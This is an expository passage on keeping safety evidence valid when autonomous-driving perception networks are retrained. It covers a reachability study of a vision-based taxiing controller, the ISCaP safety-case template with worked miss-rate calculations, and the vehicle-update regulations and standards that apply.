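A test with no regressions gives only limited assurance. If the new car passes 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios that the old car passed, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the new car fails in less than 0.03% of the scenarios that the old one would pass. If a car meets 100 such scenarios a day, it could still have one new failure every 33 days. A fixed test set also becomes less informative if engineers keep retraining the driver until it passes.

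### A controller that improved in one area and got worse in another

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) estimated the whole region in which a controller fails, rather than sampling scenarios. They simulated a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network used images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a steering command.

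The researchers estimated which combinations of starting position and heading would lead the aircraft to leave the runway. They sampled about a million combinations and trained another network to approximate the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. This took about 15 hours in total, whereas simulating a full run from each sampled combination would have taken an estimated 70 days.

The researchers then added images from the unsafe region of one runway to the original training data and retrained the controller. The unsafe region shrank by 20% overall. On another runway, the network's average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs. But in one part of that runway's map, the retrained controller was unsafe where the old one had been safe. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning something new.

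The study also included a safety layer, a learned monitor that slowed the aircraft slightly each time it classified an image as coming from the unsafe region. With the original controller, this reduced the unsafe region from 25.75% of all states to 14.83%. The researchers trained the monitor on images labelled safe or unsafe according to the original controller's behaviour. They reported the effects of retraining and of the safety layer separately, but did not report the effect of using the old monitor with the new controller.

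Using the old monitor with the retrained controller could be dangerous where the old controller was safe but the new one is not. The monitor would have learned to treat similar images as safe, so it would raise no alarm there. Comparing the two maps would show engineers where to look for this problem.

The maps are approximate because a trained network draws their boundaries. The simulated aircraft had only three state variables and no traffic around it. A car among pedestrians and other vehicles has many more variables, and Chakraborty and colleagues leave self-driving cars to future work.

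### Confining the change in a safety case

If the parts of a safety case are sufficiently separate, engineers can replace the evidence for one part after an update and keep the rest. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, designed a template called ISCaP to do this for perception networks. For each dangerous situation, it multiplies three upper bounds:

crash probability ≤ *E* × *M* × *K*.

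*E* is how often the situation occurs, *M* is the probability of a dangerous sequence of perception errors in that situation, and *K* is the probability that such a sequence leads to a crash.

Salay and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A lidar network checks for the vehicle ten times a second. If the network misses it for long enough, the car stops braking and may start to accelerate. They calculated that an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five missed frames, could make a crash unavoidable in the worst case. The tracking software keeps track of the vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

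In tests on recorded data, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. The researchers raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for chance, with a larger margin for crowded scenes because they had only 67 crowded frames. Assuming that misses in different frames were independent, they calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach as 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gave an *M* of about 0.01%. With one such approach every 500 metres and *K* set to 1, this allows up to one crash every 5,000 km.

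After engineers retrain the network, they measure only the miss rates again, using the same test images. A program can recalculate everything else. The recalculation can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Suppose that, with margins included, retraining reduces the miss rate in ordinary scenes from 6.7% to 5% but raises it in crowded scenes from 11% to 13%. About 97% of scenes are ordinary, so the average miss rate falls by nearly a quarter. But long sequences of misses are much more likely in crowded scenes, so *M* rises from about 0.01% to 0.04%, and the permitted crash rate would be four times as high.

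The separation depends on how misses cluster as well as how often they occur. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a network may miss an unusual vehicle in every frame. Suppose that 1% of stopped vehicles are trailers that a retrained network never detects. These trailers add only about one percentage point to the miss rate, but they cause a dangerous sequence of misses in 1% of approaches, 100 times the calculated value of *M*.

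ISCaP also assumes that every other component works as designed and that replacing the perception network does not change how often each situation occurs. Salay and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable unless the driving software adapts to the network's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads. It is much less reasonable for an end-to-end driver, because retraining can change both what the car detects and how it drives. If the new driver approaches stopped vehicles faster, both *E* and the number of missed frames that leads to a crash change.

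Setting *K* to 1 means assuming that the safety layer catches none of the network's errors, so the bound stays valid if coverage falls. A developer who wants a tighter bound might measure 95% coverage for missed vehicles and reduce *K* to 0.05. But retraining the network can change which vehicles it misses, and the layer may detect fewer of those. A value of *K* below 1 therefore depends on the network, and the developer has to test the layer again with the new network's errors.

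The taxiing study gives another reason to be careful with tests of perception alone. Some large estimation errors were harmless because the steering formula could tolerate them, while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. ISCaP is meant to avoid this problem by counting only errors that fit a dangerous pattern, but engineers have to identify those patterns correctly for the system as a whole.

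### What rules and standards ask for after an update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to vehicles. Its original version requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system and other systems depend on each other, and to assess whether an update affects systems an authority has already approved or others the vehicle needs to operate safely. A manufacturer that retrained a learned driver would therefore have good reason to examine the safety layer too, but the regulation does not prescribe a measurement of coverage.

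Drafts of a separate UN regulation for automated driving systems called for manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, and to report on cars in service. Joint results would fit naturally in a safety case for the whole driving system.

Industry standards approach the problem in different ways. Salako and Muhammad summarise four of them:

- ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, such as a network that fails to recognise an unusual trailer. It calls for design, verification and validation measures, and for further activities once the vehicle is in operation.
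- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components and gives guidance on how to build a convincing safety argument for them.
- UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety case for an autonomous system.
- ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It requires tests of individual software units and of the integrated software, as well as control over changes.

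Their summary mentions no requirement in any of the four to measure the driver and safety layer together after every retraining. Integration tests under ISO 26262 could include the pair, but showing that the two work together correctly doesn't provide an estimate of how many crashes they will have.

ISO 26262 also allows arguments based on a component's earlier use. But a safety layer's service record covers only the hazards that earlier drivers created, even if the layer has been in service for years and its code has not changed.
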